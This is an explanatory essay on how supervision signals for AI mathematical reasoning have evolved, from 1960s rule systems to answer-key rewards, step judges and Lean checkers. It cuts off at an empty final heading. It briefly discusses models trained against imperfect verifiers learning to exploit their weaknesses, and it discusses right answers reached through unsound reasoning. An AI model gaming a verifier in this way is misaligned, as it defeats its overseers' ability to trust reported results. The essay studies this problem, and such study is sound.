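# How supervision of AI mathematical reasoning has evolved, and where it may stall

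## What can a supervision signal certify?

Mathematical reasoning in artificial intelligence means using computers to solve mathematical problems and prove theorems. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, at first with hand-written rules and now mostly with large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of text. Whatever the method, the system needs a supervision signal, which indicates whether its mathematics is any good. The signal may come from an answer key, a teacher's worked solution, a program that checks proofs, or a mathematician who reads them. A verifier is a program, model or person that accepts, rejects or scores a piece of mathematics.

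Each supervision signal checks some property of the mathematics and leaves the rest unchecked. Much of the field's history consists of researchers finding out what their current signal doesn't check and looking for another.

### Imitation and reward

A language model writes a solution one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the problem and everything written so far. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Most models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they give an answer, which can improve their accuracy. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues,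 2021) reports that a model with six billion parameters solved 20.6% of school math problems when trained to write out its reasoning, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the answer.

A model first learns language in general by predicting the next token of ordinary text. At this stage, the text itself supplies the supervision signal (Chen and Jiang, 2026, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*). Training specifically for mathematics then takes one of two forms.

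One is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The trainer collects problems $x$ with worked solutions $y$ and adjusts the model to maximise

$$\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which means that at every point in the teacher's solution the teacher's next token becomes more probable. The signal here vouches for the teacher's text and for nothing the model writes on its own. A correct solution by another route earns no credit.

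The other form is reward. The model writes its own solution, a verifier scores it, and training makes highly scored solutions more probable. One popular method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. When the verifier is an automatic check, such as a comparison with an answer key, this is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Nobody has to write a worked solution, and the system can find methods that no teacher had shown it. But training also reinforces any mistakes the verifier accepts.

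### Checking during training and checking afterwards

A verifier can also be used after training. In best-of-N, the system samples N solutions to a problem and submits the one the verifier scores highest. In an early version, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. On new problems, they again sampled 100 solutions and kept the top-scoring one. The gain was about what they would have expected from a model thirty times larger.

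The main alternative to best-of-N is majority voting, which samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer. *A Survey on Feedback-based Multi-step Reasoning for Large Language Models on Mathematics* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods. Voting needs no verifier, but it does need answers that can match, so it is little use for proofs.

Using a verifier for selection carries different risks from using it for training. In selection, a verifier's mistake produces one bad answer and leaves the model unchanged, though a long enough search tends to turn up such mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues saw results improve up to about 400 samples per problem and then decline, and they suspected that the larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. In training, a mistake changes the model itself. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits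 of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, warn that a model trained against an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit its weaknesses. They did not measure this effect, since their experiments concern selection on programming tasks.

### Answer, step, argument, statement

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s and writing 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. It would also turn 13/34, which is about 0.38, into 1/4. Apart from trivial cases such as shared final zeros, the method works for only four two-digit fractions below one: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

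Suppose a pupil reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. An answer check accepts the work because 1/4 matches the key. A competent step judge rejects it at the step where the sixes are crossed out. A formal checker accepts a proof that 16/64 = 1/4, because the equation is true and can be proved with ordinary arithmetic, but that proof doesn't use the pupil's step.

Language models do the same sort of thing. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this cancellation as its example of "numerical coincidence", one of six kinds of unsound route to a right answer that annotators found in the output of a small model trained on answer rewards. They counted 22 cases of numerical coincidence. The team also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems for which every right answer from the small model had rested on unsound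 reasoning. Reasoning was also unsound in 4 of 29 right answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from its smaller o4-mini.

Checking the final answer certifies very little about the rest of the solution, but it takes few resources and can be strict about the answer itself. The answer grader in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) accepts any equivalent form of the right answer, however bad the argument for it. Its rules state that a wrong answer fails even if the solution contains a correct argument elsewhere.

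Judging each step of a proof can catch faulty reasoning, but a proof can be incomplete even if every step is correct. In user studies of *LeanSide* (2026), a system for checking proofs written in ordinary language, experts marked 1038 steps as correct and 117 as wrong. Although about 90% of the steps were correct, only 56 of the 137 proofs were fully correct. Another 24 contained only correct steps but were incomplete.

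An argument can also survive a bad step. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts separate fatal errors, which invalidate the proof, from recoverable ones such as a slip of notation. The experts also read past the first error, since the earliest mistake in a model's proof is often trivial. By contrast, the grading instructions in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) require the judging model to go through the steps in order, stop at any error and return a yes or a no. Taken literally, these instructions would fail a sound proof over a slip of notation. A verdict on the whole argument therefore depends on what the grader counts as failure, and two careful graders may disagree about that.

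A formal checker removes that latitude. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small core program called the kernel checks every inference and rejects any proof with a gap. The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the statement as typed, but not that the statement is the one intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems stated in Lean, calls a formal statement that misses the intended meaning a "misformalization" and describes correct translation as notoriously difficult. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) used Lean to judge solutions written in ordinary language, and an automated check of 314 successfully proved statements found that 22.9% had the form X = X. For the pupil, such a statement would be 1/4 = 1/4, which Lean can prove without checking the pupil's reasoning.

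Even when a formal statement is faithful and its formal proof is complete, the proof on paper may be wrong. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) began with a draft proof from ChatGPT, which Aristotle, an automated prover made by the company Harmonic, turned into a finished formal proof in Lean. Only afterwards did the mathematicians notice that the draft relied on a function being one-to-one when it was not. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language to see how it had succeeded, and found that Aristotle had substituted a different function that worked. The checker had correctly accepted a proof of the theorem, but it was not the proof in the draft.

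### False accepts and false rejects

A verifier can err by passing wrong work (a false accept) or by failing correct work (a false reject). Researchers mostly call these errors false positives and false negatives, but they disagree about which is which. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses "false negative" for accepting an invalid proof, while Stroebl and colleagues use it for rejecting correct work. The terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid this confusion.

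Reducing one of the two errors usually increases the other. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts tuned to find mistakes led models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. How much either error matters depends on how much of the incoming work is correct.

Suppose a verifier passes 95% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and it checks 2,000 candidate proofs, of which 5% are correct. It accepts 95 of the 100 correct proofs and 190 of the 1,900 wrong ones, so only a third of the 285 proofs it accepts are correct.

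In general, if a share $p$ of the candidates is correct, and the verifier passes a share $\tau$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, the correct share of what it accepts is

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

Drawing more samples helps only up to a point. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calls this fraction the precision ceiling and gives an exact formula for a system that draws N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Its chance of being right is the ceiling multiplied by $1-(1-s)^N$, where $s$ is the chance that a single candidate passes. In the example, $s$ is 14.25%, so ten samples give a 26% chance of submitting a correct proof and a hundred give 33%. The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is called pass@k. If each candidate independently has a 5% chance of being correct, pass@100 is 99.4%, but the verifier can't reliably distinguish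 the correct proofs from the incorrect ones it also accepts.

A similar pattern appears with majority voting on real data. Iyengar reports that for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, majority-vote accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems stalled near 43%, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample reached 98%. Adding more judges also helps less than it might seem to, because they tend to accept the same wrong answers. On a subset of MATH, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

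False accepts matter much more than false rejects here. If the verifier in the example passed every correct proof, the correct share of its accepted proofs would rise from 33.3% to 34.5%. If it instead passed 1% of the wrong proofs rather than 10%, the share would rise to 83%. Stroebl and colleagues make the same point about selection in general: after a false reject one can draw another sample, but a false accept is returned as the answer. Long proofs are the exception, because each correct step is another chance for a false reject. By the arithmetic in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a judge that wrongly flags one correct step in a thousand will pass a correct 60-step proof 94% of the time, but a judge that wrongly flags one in a hundred will pass it only about 55% of the time.

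If the verifier stays the same but the problems get harder, fewer candidates are correct, and an accepted proof is less likely to be correct. When half the candidates are correct, 90% of those the verifier accepts are correct. At 5% the figure is a third, and at 1% it is under 9%. In each case, acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by 9.5. That is enough to settle the matter on easy problems, but on hard ones an accepted proof is still probably wrong, and somebody has to read it. A rate near 5% is realistic. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind sweep through open problems posed by Paul Erdős in which 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct".

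Assuming that the verifier's error rates stay fixed is also optimistic. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as judges and found that they recognised correct solutions less often on harder problems. Their ability to reject wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty, but it fell substantially when stronger models wrote the solutions, because those models' mistakes are harder to spot. Acceptance rates of 95% for valid proofs and 10% for invalid ones are also optimistic for advanced mathematics. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and 26.7% of invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% and 62.1%. If 5% of candidate proofs were valid, about 13% of those GPT-5.5 accepted would be valid, and under 8% of those Claude Opus 4.8 accepted. The team deliberately kept proofs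 on which a judging model gave inconsistent verdicts, so ordinary proofs should be easier to judge.

### The signals in historical order

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces rule-based systems to the 1960s, though the first theorem-proving programs are slightly older. The other dates mark roughly when each signal came into use for training or checking AI systems. Most are still used, often together.

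| Signal | Approximate date | What it vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 1950s–60s | That the output follows the programmer's rules |
| Annotated equations | 2014 | The equation, and through it the answer |
| Worked solutions to imitate | 2017 | The teacher's text, not the model's |
| Formal proof checkers, applied to language models | Early 2020s | The whole argument, for the statement as formalised |
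| Known answers, used to train a verifier | 2021 | The final answer |
| Judges of single steps | 2022–23 | Each step, as far as the judge is reliable |
| Known answers, used directly as a reward (RLVR) | 2024–25 | The final answer |
| Models that grade whole written proofs | 2025 | The whole argument, as far as the grader is reliable |

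## What supervised the rule-based and template systems?

To solve an arithmetic or algebra word problem, a system has to turn the text into equations and then solve them. Computers could already solve the equations in the 1960s, so early work on word problems concentrated on turning text into equations. The supervision came from whoever wrote the equations or the rules for producing them.

### The programmer as supervisor

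Bobrow's 1964 MIT doctoral thesis, *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, described STUDENT, a program that read algebra problems in a restricted form of English. Hand-written patterns broke the text into simple "kernel" sentences. Further patterns turned these into equations, which the program then tried to solve.

One example in the thesis asks for two consecutive numbers that add up to 111. STUDENT replaced the phrase "two numbers" with "one of the numbers and the other number", which gave it two separate quantities. It then produced the equations $a + b = 111$ and $a = 1 + b$ and solved them to get 56 and 55. The second equation depends on a rule that "consecutive to" means "one more than". In ordinary English it could equally mean "one less than", but the program needed a single reading.

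Another example asks how long a jet takes to fly from New York to Los Angeles, given the distance and the plane's average speed. The problem's sentences didn't yield enough equations, so STUDENT retrieved the rule that distance equals speed times time from its store of general facts. It also printed its assumption that "speed" meant the average speed of the jet. If it still couldn't solve a problem after such steps, it prompted the user for more information.

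Nothing in this process learned from data. The only supervisor was Bobrow, who wrote the patterns and transcribed textbook problems into English that the patterns could match. The printed assumptions gave a user some chance to catch a misreading, but a sentence that matched the wrong pattern could still produce solvable equations and a wrong answer.

In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues group STUDENT with James Slagle's program from the same period, which solved symbolic integrals from first-year calculus. They note that such systems relied on handcrafted rules and stayed within narrow domains. Anyone can check an integral by differentiating it, but no calculation on STUDENT's equations could show that they matched the word problem.

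### Templates learned from examples

Fifty years later, Kushman, Artzi and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Automatically Solve Algebra Word Problems*, replaced the hand-written patterns with equation templates that a program extracted from labelled examples. The program makes a template from a system of equations by replacing each variable with an unknown slot, written $u$, and each number that appears in the text with a number slot, written $n$. Numbers that don't appear in the text, such as the 0.01 that turns a percentage into a fraction, stay as constants.

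Their running example concerns an amusement park that sells two kinds of tickets, at $1.50 for children and $4 for adults. On one day 278 people enter and pay $792 in total. How many children and how many adults came? The matching template is

$$u_1 + u_2 - n_1 = 0, \qquad n_2 u_1 + n_3 u_2 - n_4 = 0.$$

The system next has to align the slots with the text, which means pairing each number slot with a number and each unknown slot with a noun. Here $n_1$ is 278, $n_2$ is 1.50, $n_3$ is 4 and $n_4$ is 792, while the two unknowns go with "Tickets" in "Tickets for children" and "tickets" in "Adult tickets". Filling the slots gives

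$$x + y = 278, \qquad 1.5x + 4y = 792.$$

If all 278 visitors had been children, they would have paid $417. The remaining $375 comes from the extra $2.50 each adult paid, so there were 150 adults and 128 children.

The difficulty lies in finding that alignment among all the others. The problem contains five numbers, counting the 2 in "2 kinds of tickets", so there are already 120 ways to fill four number slots. With the choice of nouns and templates included, an average problem in the collection had about four million possible derivations, a derivation being a template, an alignment and the resulting answer. The system gave each derivation $y$ of a problem $x$ a probability based on weighted clues. The word "chemist", for instance, suggests a template for mixtures, and an answer in positive whole numbers is more plausible than one without. Training adjusted the weights $\theta$ to maximise

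$$\sum_i \log \sum_{y:\,V_i(y)=1} p(y \mid x_i;\theta),$$

where $V_i(y)$ is 1 if the derivation passes a check and 0 if it fails. This $V$ is the supervision signal, and Kushman and colleagues tried two versions of it. One required the right system of equations, and the other only the right final numbers. Nobody labelled the alignments in either case, so the system had to work those out for itself.

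They tested both on 514 problems from Algebra.com, a tutoring website, always scoring the system on problems held out of its training.

| Supervision | Right equations | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equations for five problems, nothing else | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Equations for five problems, answers for the rest | 45.7% | 46.1% |
| Equations for every problem | 66.1% | 68.7% |

Answers alone more than doubled the score. A wide gap to full equations remained because the five labelled problems supplied only five templates, which covered about 52% of the collection. On the problems those templates covered, the system trained mostly on answers solved 88%, compared with 86% for the system trained on all the equations. The system could learn to choose and fill a template as well from answers as from equations, but it couldn't learn a new template from answers.

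The scores also depend on which problems were kept. Kushman and colleagues started with 1,024 questions and removed every one whose template appeared fewer than six times, which left about half. Of the remaining problems, the fully supervised system solved 86% of those with common templates but only 51% of those with the rarest. The scoring rule was also lenient, because it ignored the order of the numbers in an answer. If the system had swapped the adult and child ticket prices, it would have found 150 children and 128 adults, and the rule would have marked this correct.

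### From choosing templates to writing equations

A system that picks from a list of templates can't solve a problem whose form isn't on the list. In *Deep Neural Solver for Math Word Problems*, Wang, Liu and Shi (2017) instead trained a neural network to translate the problem's text into an equation, one symbol at a time.

The program first replaces the numbers in the text with placeholders. Suppose Dan has 5 pens and 3 pencils, Jessica has 4 more pens and 2 fewer pencils than Dan, and we want to know how many pens and pencils Jessica has altogether. The numbers become $n_1$ to $n_4$ in order of appearance, and the network should output $x = n_1 + n_3 + n_2 - n_4$, which gives 10. Hand-written rules still play a small role, with five of them blocking ungrammatical output such as two operators in a row.

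A network of this kind needs many problems labelled with equations. The team collected over 60,000 Chinese primary-school problems, with solutions in ordinary prose, from education websites and wrote a rule-based program to extract the equations and answers. The program was accurate but had to discard many problems. The resulting dataset, Math23K, has 23,161 problems and 2,187 templates, compared with 28 in the Algebra.com collection.

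On Math23K, the network solved 58.1% of held-out problems, and an improved version of the 2014 template solver solved 42.1%. When the training and test problems shared no templates, the network solved 47.5% and the template solver 15.1%, so the network could produce equations of a form absent from its training data. On the small Algebra.com collection, however, the network solved about 17% at best, while the template solver solved 79.7%.

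A much cruder baseline matched each new problem to the training problem with the most similar wording and copied that problem's template. It solved 47.2% of Math23K, more than the template solver did. Wang and colleagues got their best result, 64.7%, by copying the template when the wording was similar enough and using the network otherwise. These results suggest that much of the dataset can be solved by matching words.

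Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) created richer labels in *MathQA*. They designed a language for writing solutions as programs of operations and used it to annotate AQuA, an existing collection of math problems. They described earlier datasets as either small or lacking such precise labels, which they attributed to the difficulty of annotation.

A label of either kind records one solution, though a problem may have several. Hong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Fixing*, give the example of a truck that travels 100 kilometres in 2 hours and continues at the same speed for another 3.5 hours. The total distance can be written as $(100/2) \times (2 + 3.5)$ or as $100 + (100/2) \times 3.5$, and both equal 275 kilometres. A network trained to imitate the first expression gets no credit for producing the second.

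### Right answers from wrong equations

Training on answers alone avoids that problem and takes much less work, since answers are easy to find online. In *Learning from Explicit and Implicit Supervision Jointly For Algebra Word Problems*, Upadhyay, Chang and colleagues (2016) collected problems with numerical solutions with almost no manual work, and gained 4.6 percentage points by training on them alongside labelled equations.

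But many different equations can produce the same number. Researchers call an equation or program spurious when it reaches the right answer by coincidence, just as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 happens to give 1/4. Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* that training on such solutions can make a model produce wrong solutions or answers on other questions.

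*Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021) includes this problem: Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5. Jack gives Mary 3 pens. How many does Jack have now? The answer is $8 - 3 = 5$, but Mary also started with 5 pens, so a program that copies her number would pass a check of the final answer. If Jack had started with 9 pens, the right answer would be 6 and the program would still give 5.

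Methods that search for an equation to fit a known answer can have this problem. When Hong and colleagues' network writes an expression with the wrong result, their method looks for a symbol to change that would correct the result, then trains the network on the repaired expression as though a person had labelled it. Suppose the network proposes $5 + 3$ for Jack's pens. The only single change that gives 5 is to replace the 5 with a 2, which is one of the constants the method allows. The repaired equation, $2 + 3 = 5$, has nothing to do with the story, but it goes into the training data. The method keeps several repairs for each problem, so the right equation may end up there too. Hong and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of solvers trained on equations, but the comparison counts right answers, including those from spurious equations.

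How often a wrong equation gives the right answer depends on how much freedom the system has. In the 2014 template experiments, the share of right answers exceeded the share of right equations by only 0.4 percentage points for the system trained mostly on answers. There were five templates, and choosing the wrong one rarely gave the right pair of numbers. A network that can combine any numbers with any operators can reach the right answer by luck in far more ways.

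One remedy is to check whether a solution fits both the question and the answer. Earlier methods mostly filtered out suspicious solutions using rules of thumb or the model's own confidence. Shao and colleagues instead trained their model to maximize the information its solutions carried about the question and answer. This improved results on four question-answering datasets, and the models produced correct solutions more often.

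### Right equations for the wrong reasons

A correct equation in the training data doesn't guarantee that the network learns to read the problem. Patel and colleagues trained three solvers in the usual way, on complete English problems with labelled equations, then deleted the question from every test problem, leaving only the story. The best solver still got 77.7% right on MAWPS and 64.4% on ASDiv-A, two standard datasets. With the questions included, the best scores were 88.7% and 82.2%.

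Some of this is less damning than it sounds, because a person told only that Jack had 8 pens and gave 3 away would also guess that the question is how many he has left. But Patel and colleagues then built a solver that had no information about word order, and it scored 77.9% on MAWPS and 51.2% on ASDiv-A. This solver usually attended to a single word. Given a story in which John delivers 3 letters at "every" house and visits 8 houses, it multiplied and correctly got 24. When the problem instead gave 24 letters in all and asked for the number of houses, the solver still attended to "every", multiplied again and answered 72. Patel and colleagues claim only that a solver this brittle can score well on the standard datasets, not that all solvers work this way.

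SVAMP is a stricter test, with 1,000 problems written by hand as variations on 100 problems from ASDiv-A. Some variations keep the story but change the question. Others reverse who gives what to whom or add an irrelevant fact. Every problem is at a fourth-grade level or below and needs at most two operations.

The best solver scored 43.8% on SVAMP. The one without word order fell to 18.3%, not far above the 11.7% a program could get by always choosing the most common template. An extra number in the text was especially harmful. The best solver was right on 78.3% of SVAMP problems with two numbers and 25.4% of those with three. Adding SVAMP problems to the training data raised the best score on new ones to about 65%, so narrow training data explains part of the failure but apparently not all of it. These solvers were small networks trained on a few thousand problems, and large language models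 have since learned to solve much harder mathematics.

### The cost of each new form

These signals could verify only arithmetic within a fixed form. Once a system had written its equations, an ordinary solver reliably computed the answer. But whether the equations matched the story depended on a programmer's patterns or on resemblance to labelled examples, and checking against an answer key could reveal a mismatch only when it changed the final number.

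Extending these systems to new kinds of problems or wording took more human work each time. STUDENT needed a new pattern for each new turn of phrase. The template solver needed a labelled example of each new kind of algebra problem before its candidates could include the right equations. About half of that 2014 system's errors came from nested phrases, such as "the difference between twice one number and another." The neural solver could generate new equations, but only with a single unknown and no powers. Wang and colleagues left systems of equations and nonlinear problems for later work, although STUDENT had handled simultaneous equations in 1964.

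The labels also left out the reasons. The expression $(100/2) \times (2 + 3.5)$ doesn't show that 100/2 is a speed, or that the speed stays the same for the whole journey. A problem that asks for a proof may have no equation to label.

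## What did training on worked solutions add?

A worked solution records the reasons that an equation leaves out. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues collected about 100,000 algebra problems with worked solutions, which they called rationales. One problem is to find the probability of drawing two kings from a pack of 52 cards. An equation label would give only $6/1326 = 1/221$. The rationale also shows that there are 1,326 ways to draw two cards and 6 ways to draw two of the four kings.

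The AQuA collection, which Amini and colleagues later annotated, began with 34,202 multiple-choice questions from websites that help people prepare for exams such as the GMAT. Crowdworkers then added about 70,000 more by picking questions from this set and writing similar ones, each with a new rationale.

Ling and colleagues wanted a program that could find the operations leading from a question to its answer. Nobody had labelled those operations, and there were too many possible sequences to search. Worked solutions made the search manageable because each number in them gave the program an intermediate target it could reach in an operation or two. The program couldn't learn the task without these solutions. After training on them, it chose the right option out of five 36.4% of the time, while standard neural networks stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing. Most of the problems it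 solved needed only one or two operations.

Cobbe and colleagues found AQuA's problems too repetitive and its solutions poorly checked. For GSM8K, the set of school math problems they used in their experiments with verifiers, they hired people to write 8,500 new problems and explain the solutions as fully as possible in their own words. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution shows that she has 8 dozen cookies, that this makes 96, and that each person gets 6.

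### Imitation checks nothing

Cobbe and colleagues first trained their models to imitate these solutions. This rewards resemblance to a good solution but doesn't check the model's own solutions, because the training doesn't use them.

If the model gives a high probability to "biscuits" where the teacher wrote "cookies", or to 95 where the teacher wrote 96, training corrects it in the same way, though only the wrong number would make the solution wrong. Training also makes any mistake in the teacher's solution more probable.

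Imitation also gives the model no practice at recovering from its own errors, since every step it learns from follows a correct one. Cobbe and colleagues observed that once a solution goes off course, it quickly becomes unrecoverable. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from an error, it will get an eight-step solution right only 66% of the time.

Training repeatedly on the same solutions also has a drawback. As a six-billion-parameter model made more passes over GSM8K, its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to overconfidence, which leaves the model trying fewer different solutions.

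*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) estimated, by what it called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K by imitating its training set, about 57,000 times as many as the largest model it used. *TinyGSM* (2023) described small models that passed 80%. They were trained on problems and solutions written by a larger model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with the solutions in the form of short Python programs. Imitating these solutions raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 44.6% to 68.2%. To get past 80%, the team added a verifier trained on the original GSM8K problems.

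### Why writing the steps helps

A large enough model can learn to write out its steps from examples in the prompt, without further training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked solutions in the prompt before the problem to be solved. In one problem from the paper, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples contained only answers, but when they included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, this kind of prompt more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models.

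A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, however hard the problem is. If it has to answer at once, all the work must fit into the computation for the first token of the answer. Writing out the steps spreads the work over many tokens. It also puts each intermediate result into the text, where later steps can use it.

Wei and colleagues tested several explanations of the gain. To see whether extra tokens were enough, they had the model write a row of dots, as long as the equation would have been, before its answer. This did about as well as answering immediately. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, which suggests that the answer depends in some way on the text before it. Writing only an equation helped with one- or two-step problems but did little for GSM8K, apparently because its word problems are too hard to turn directly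 into equations.

The effect appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. This limit applied to prompting the models of 2022, and researchers soon trained much smaller models to write useful steps.

### A vote in place of an answer key

A model that writes out its reasoning can reach the same answer by several routes. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this to choose an answer by majority vote across several solutions.

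Suppose a model solves Beth's cookie problem seven times. Three solutions are correct and give 6. Two use four dozen as the total number of cookies and give 3. One leaves out the conversion from dozens to cookies and gives 0.5, and one leaves out the division and gives 96. The answer 6 wins the vote, even though most of the solutions are wrong, because the wrong solutions are split among different answers.

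The method needs no labels or training. With 40 samples per problem, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

The vote shows which answer the model reaches most often, which may not be the correct one. If the model usually misread the problem as four dozen cookies, 3 would win, and drawing more samples would make that outcome more certain. The vote also ignores how each solution reached its answer. If the question were to simplify 16/64, a solution that crossed out the sixes would count towards 1/4 as much as one with valid reasoning.

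Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that solution, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference, because the probabilities were very similar. They concluded that the model couldn't distinguish well between its correct and incorrect solutions.

### Training a model on its own solutions

People have to write the solutions in a collection like GSM8K, which is expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", had the model write them instead. The method starts with a few worked examples and a large set of problems with known answers, and repeats a simple loop:

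1. The model writes a solution to every problem.
2. A program keeps the solutions whose final answer matches the key and discards the rest.
3. The original model is fine-tuned on the solutions that were kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

The program takes an extra step for problems the model gets wrong. It shows the model the right answer as a hint and asks for a solution that leads to it. If the new solution reaches the answer, the program adds it to the training data without the hint, as though the model had solved the problem unaided.

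On GSM8K, a six-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 10.7% of the test problems, compared with 5.8% when it was trained to give answers directly. The scores were low, but the model had improved by learning from text it had written itself. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses the method as its main baseline, though it states that the method often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

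STaR checks only a solution's final answer, then trains the model to imitate every solution that passes. Zelikman and colleagues present not having to check the reasoning as an advantage. They assume that solutions with right answers are better, on the whole, than solutions with wrong ones.

Suppose a training problem asks for 16/64 in its lowest terms, and the model crosses out the sixes. Its answer, 1/4, matches the key, so the program keeps the solution and training makes the cancellation more probable. If the model cancels the threes in 13/34 the same way, the answer is wrong and the program discards the solution. Discarded solutions have no effect on training, so the failure doesn't make the cancellation less probable. *RL-STaR* (2024) describes a later variant, V-STaR, that trains a verifier on both correct and incorrect solutions.

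How much bad reasoning the program keeps depends on how easy it is to be right by luck. Suppose 20 of every 100 solutions are sound and reach the right answer, and the other 80 are unsound. On questions with five options, about 16 of the unsound solutions will be right by chance, making up 44% of what the program keeps. If the answer is a number that bad reasoning reaches only 1 time in 100, the figure falls to about 4%. Zelikman and colleagues warned that the program would keep many poor solutions to yes-or-no questions, and called the filtering of bad reasoning an open problem.

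In practice, sampling more varied solutions to get more training data substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning. On addition problems, this approach gradually made the model's written working meaningless, and the model stopped improving.

### Right answers, wrong reasoning

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, measured how often this happens. Their model, Minerva, was PaLM trained further on 38.5 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages and research papers. It again learned by imitation, this time of mathematical writing in general. The best published result on the MATH benchmark of competition problems had been 6.9%. The largest version of Minerva reached 33.6% with one attempt and 50.3% with voting.

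The model was not merely copying solutions from its training data. The team found none of the test problems they searched for in that data. Discarding the solutions that most resembled the official ones made little difference to the score.

But the score counted only final answers, so the team read the solutions to 100 problems by a medium-sized version of Minerva. They estimated that 8% of its right answers came with incorrect or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at the highest of the five difficulty levels. These are rough estimates, since each level had only 20 problems and the model didn't solve all of them. On easier problems, Wei and colleagues had found faulty reasoning behind only 2 of 50 right answers from another Google model.

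Faulty reasoning was more common among correct answers that were rare. Lewkowycz and colleagues read 25 correct attempts from problems where only one of 256 attempts had the right answer. They found faulty reasoning in roughly 30% of them, although their own categories add up to 40%. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 84.5% of MATH problems, but they estimated that this figure would fall to about 68% after allowing for faulty reasoning.

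One of these solutions resembles the cancelled sixes. The problem gives two acute angles, $x$ with a sine of 0.5 and $y$ with a sine of 0.4, and asks for $\sin(x+y)\sin(x-y)$. Minerva added and subtracted the sines instead of the angles, which gave $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The answer is right, but both factors are wrong and should be about 0.805 and 0.112.

This mistake is harder to expose than the pupil's. Crossing out digits fails on most fractions, so a few more problems would reveal it. But for any angles $x$ and $y$,

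$$\sin(x+y)\sin(x-y) = \sin^2 x - \sin^2 y = (\sin x + \sin y)(\sin x - \sin y),$$

so Minerva's false step gives the right product whatever the numbers are. No answer key for problems of this form could catch it. Lewkowycz and colleagues themselves listed the solution among correct answers that merely skip some explanation, so their count of faulty reasoning may be too low.

Models continued to reach some right answers through flawed reasoning even as they improved. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found such cases across a range of open models, datasets and sampling methods. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems because these had provoked such errors in a small model. On those problems, the reasoning was unsound in 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 right answers and 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26. Rates on ordinary problems should be lower.

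### Are the written steps the reasoning the model used?

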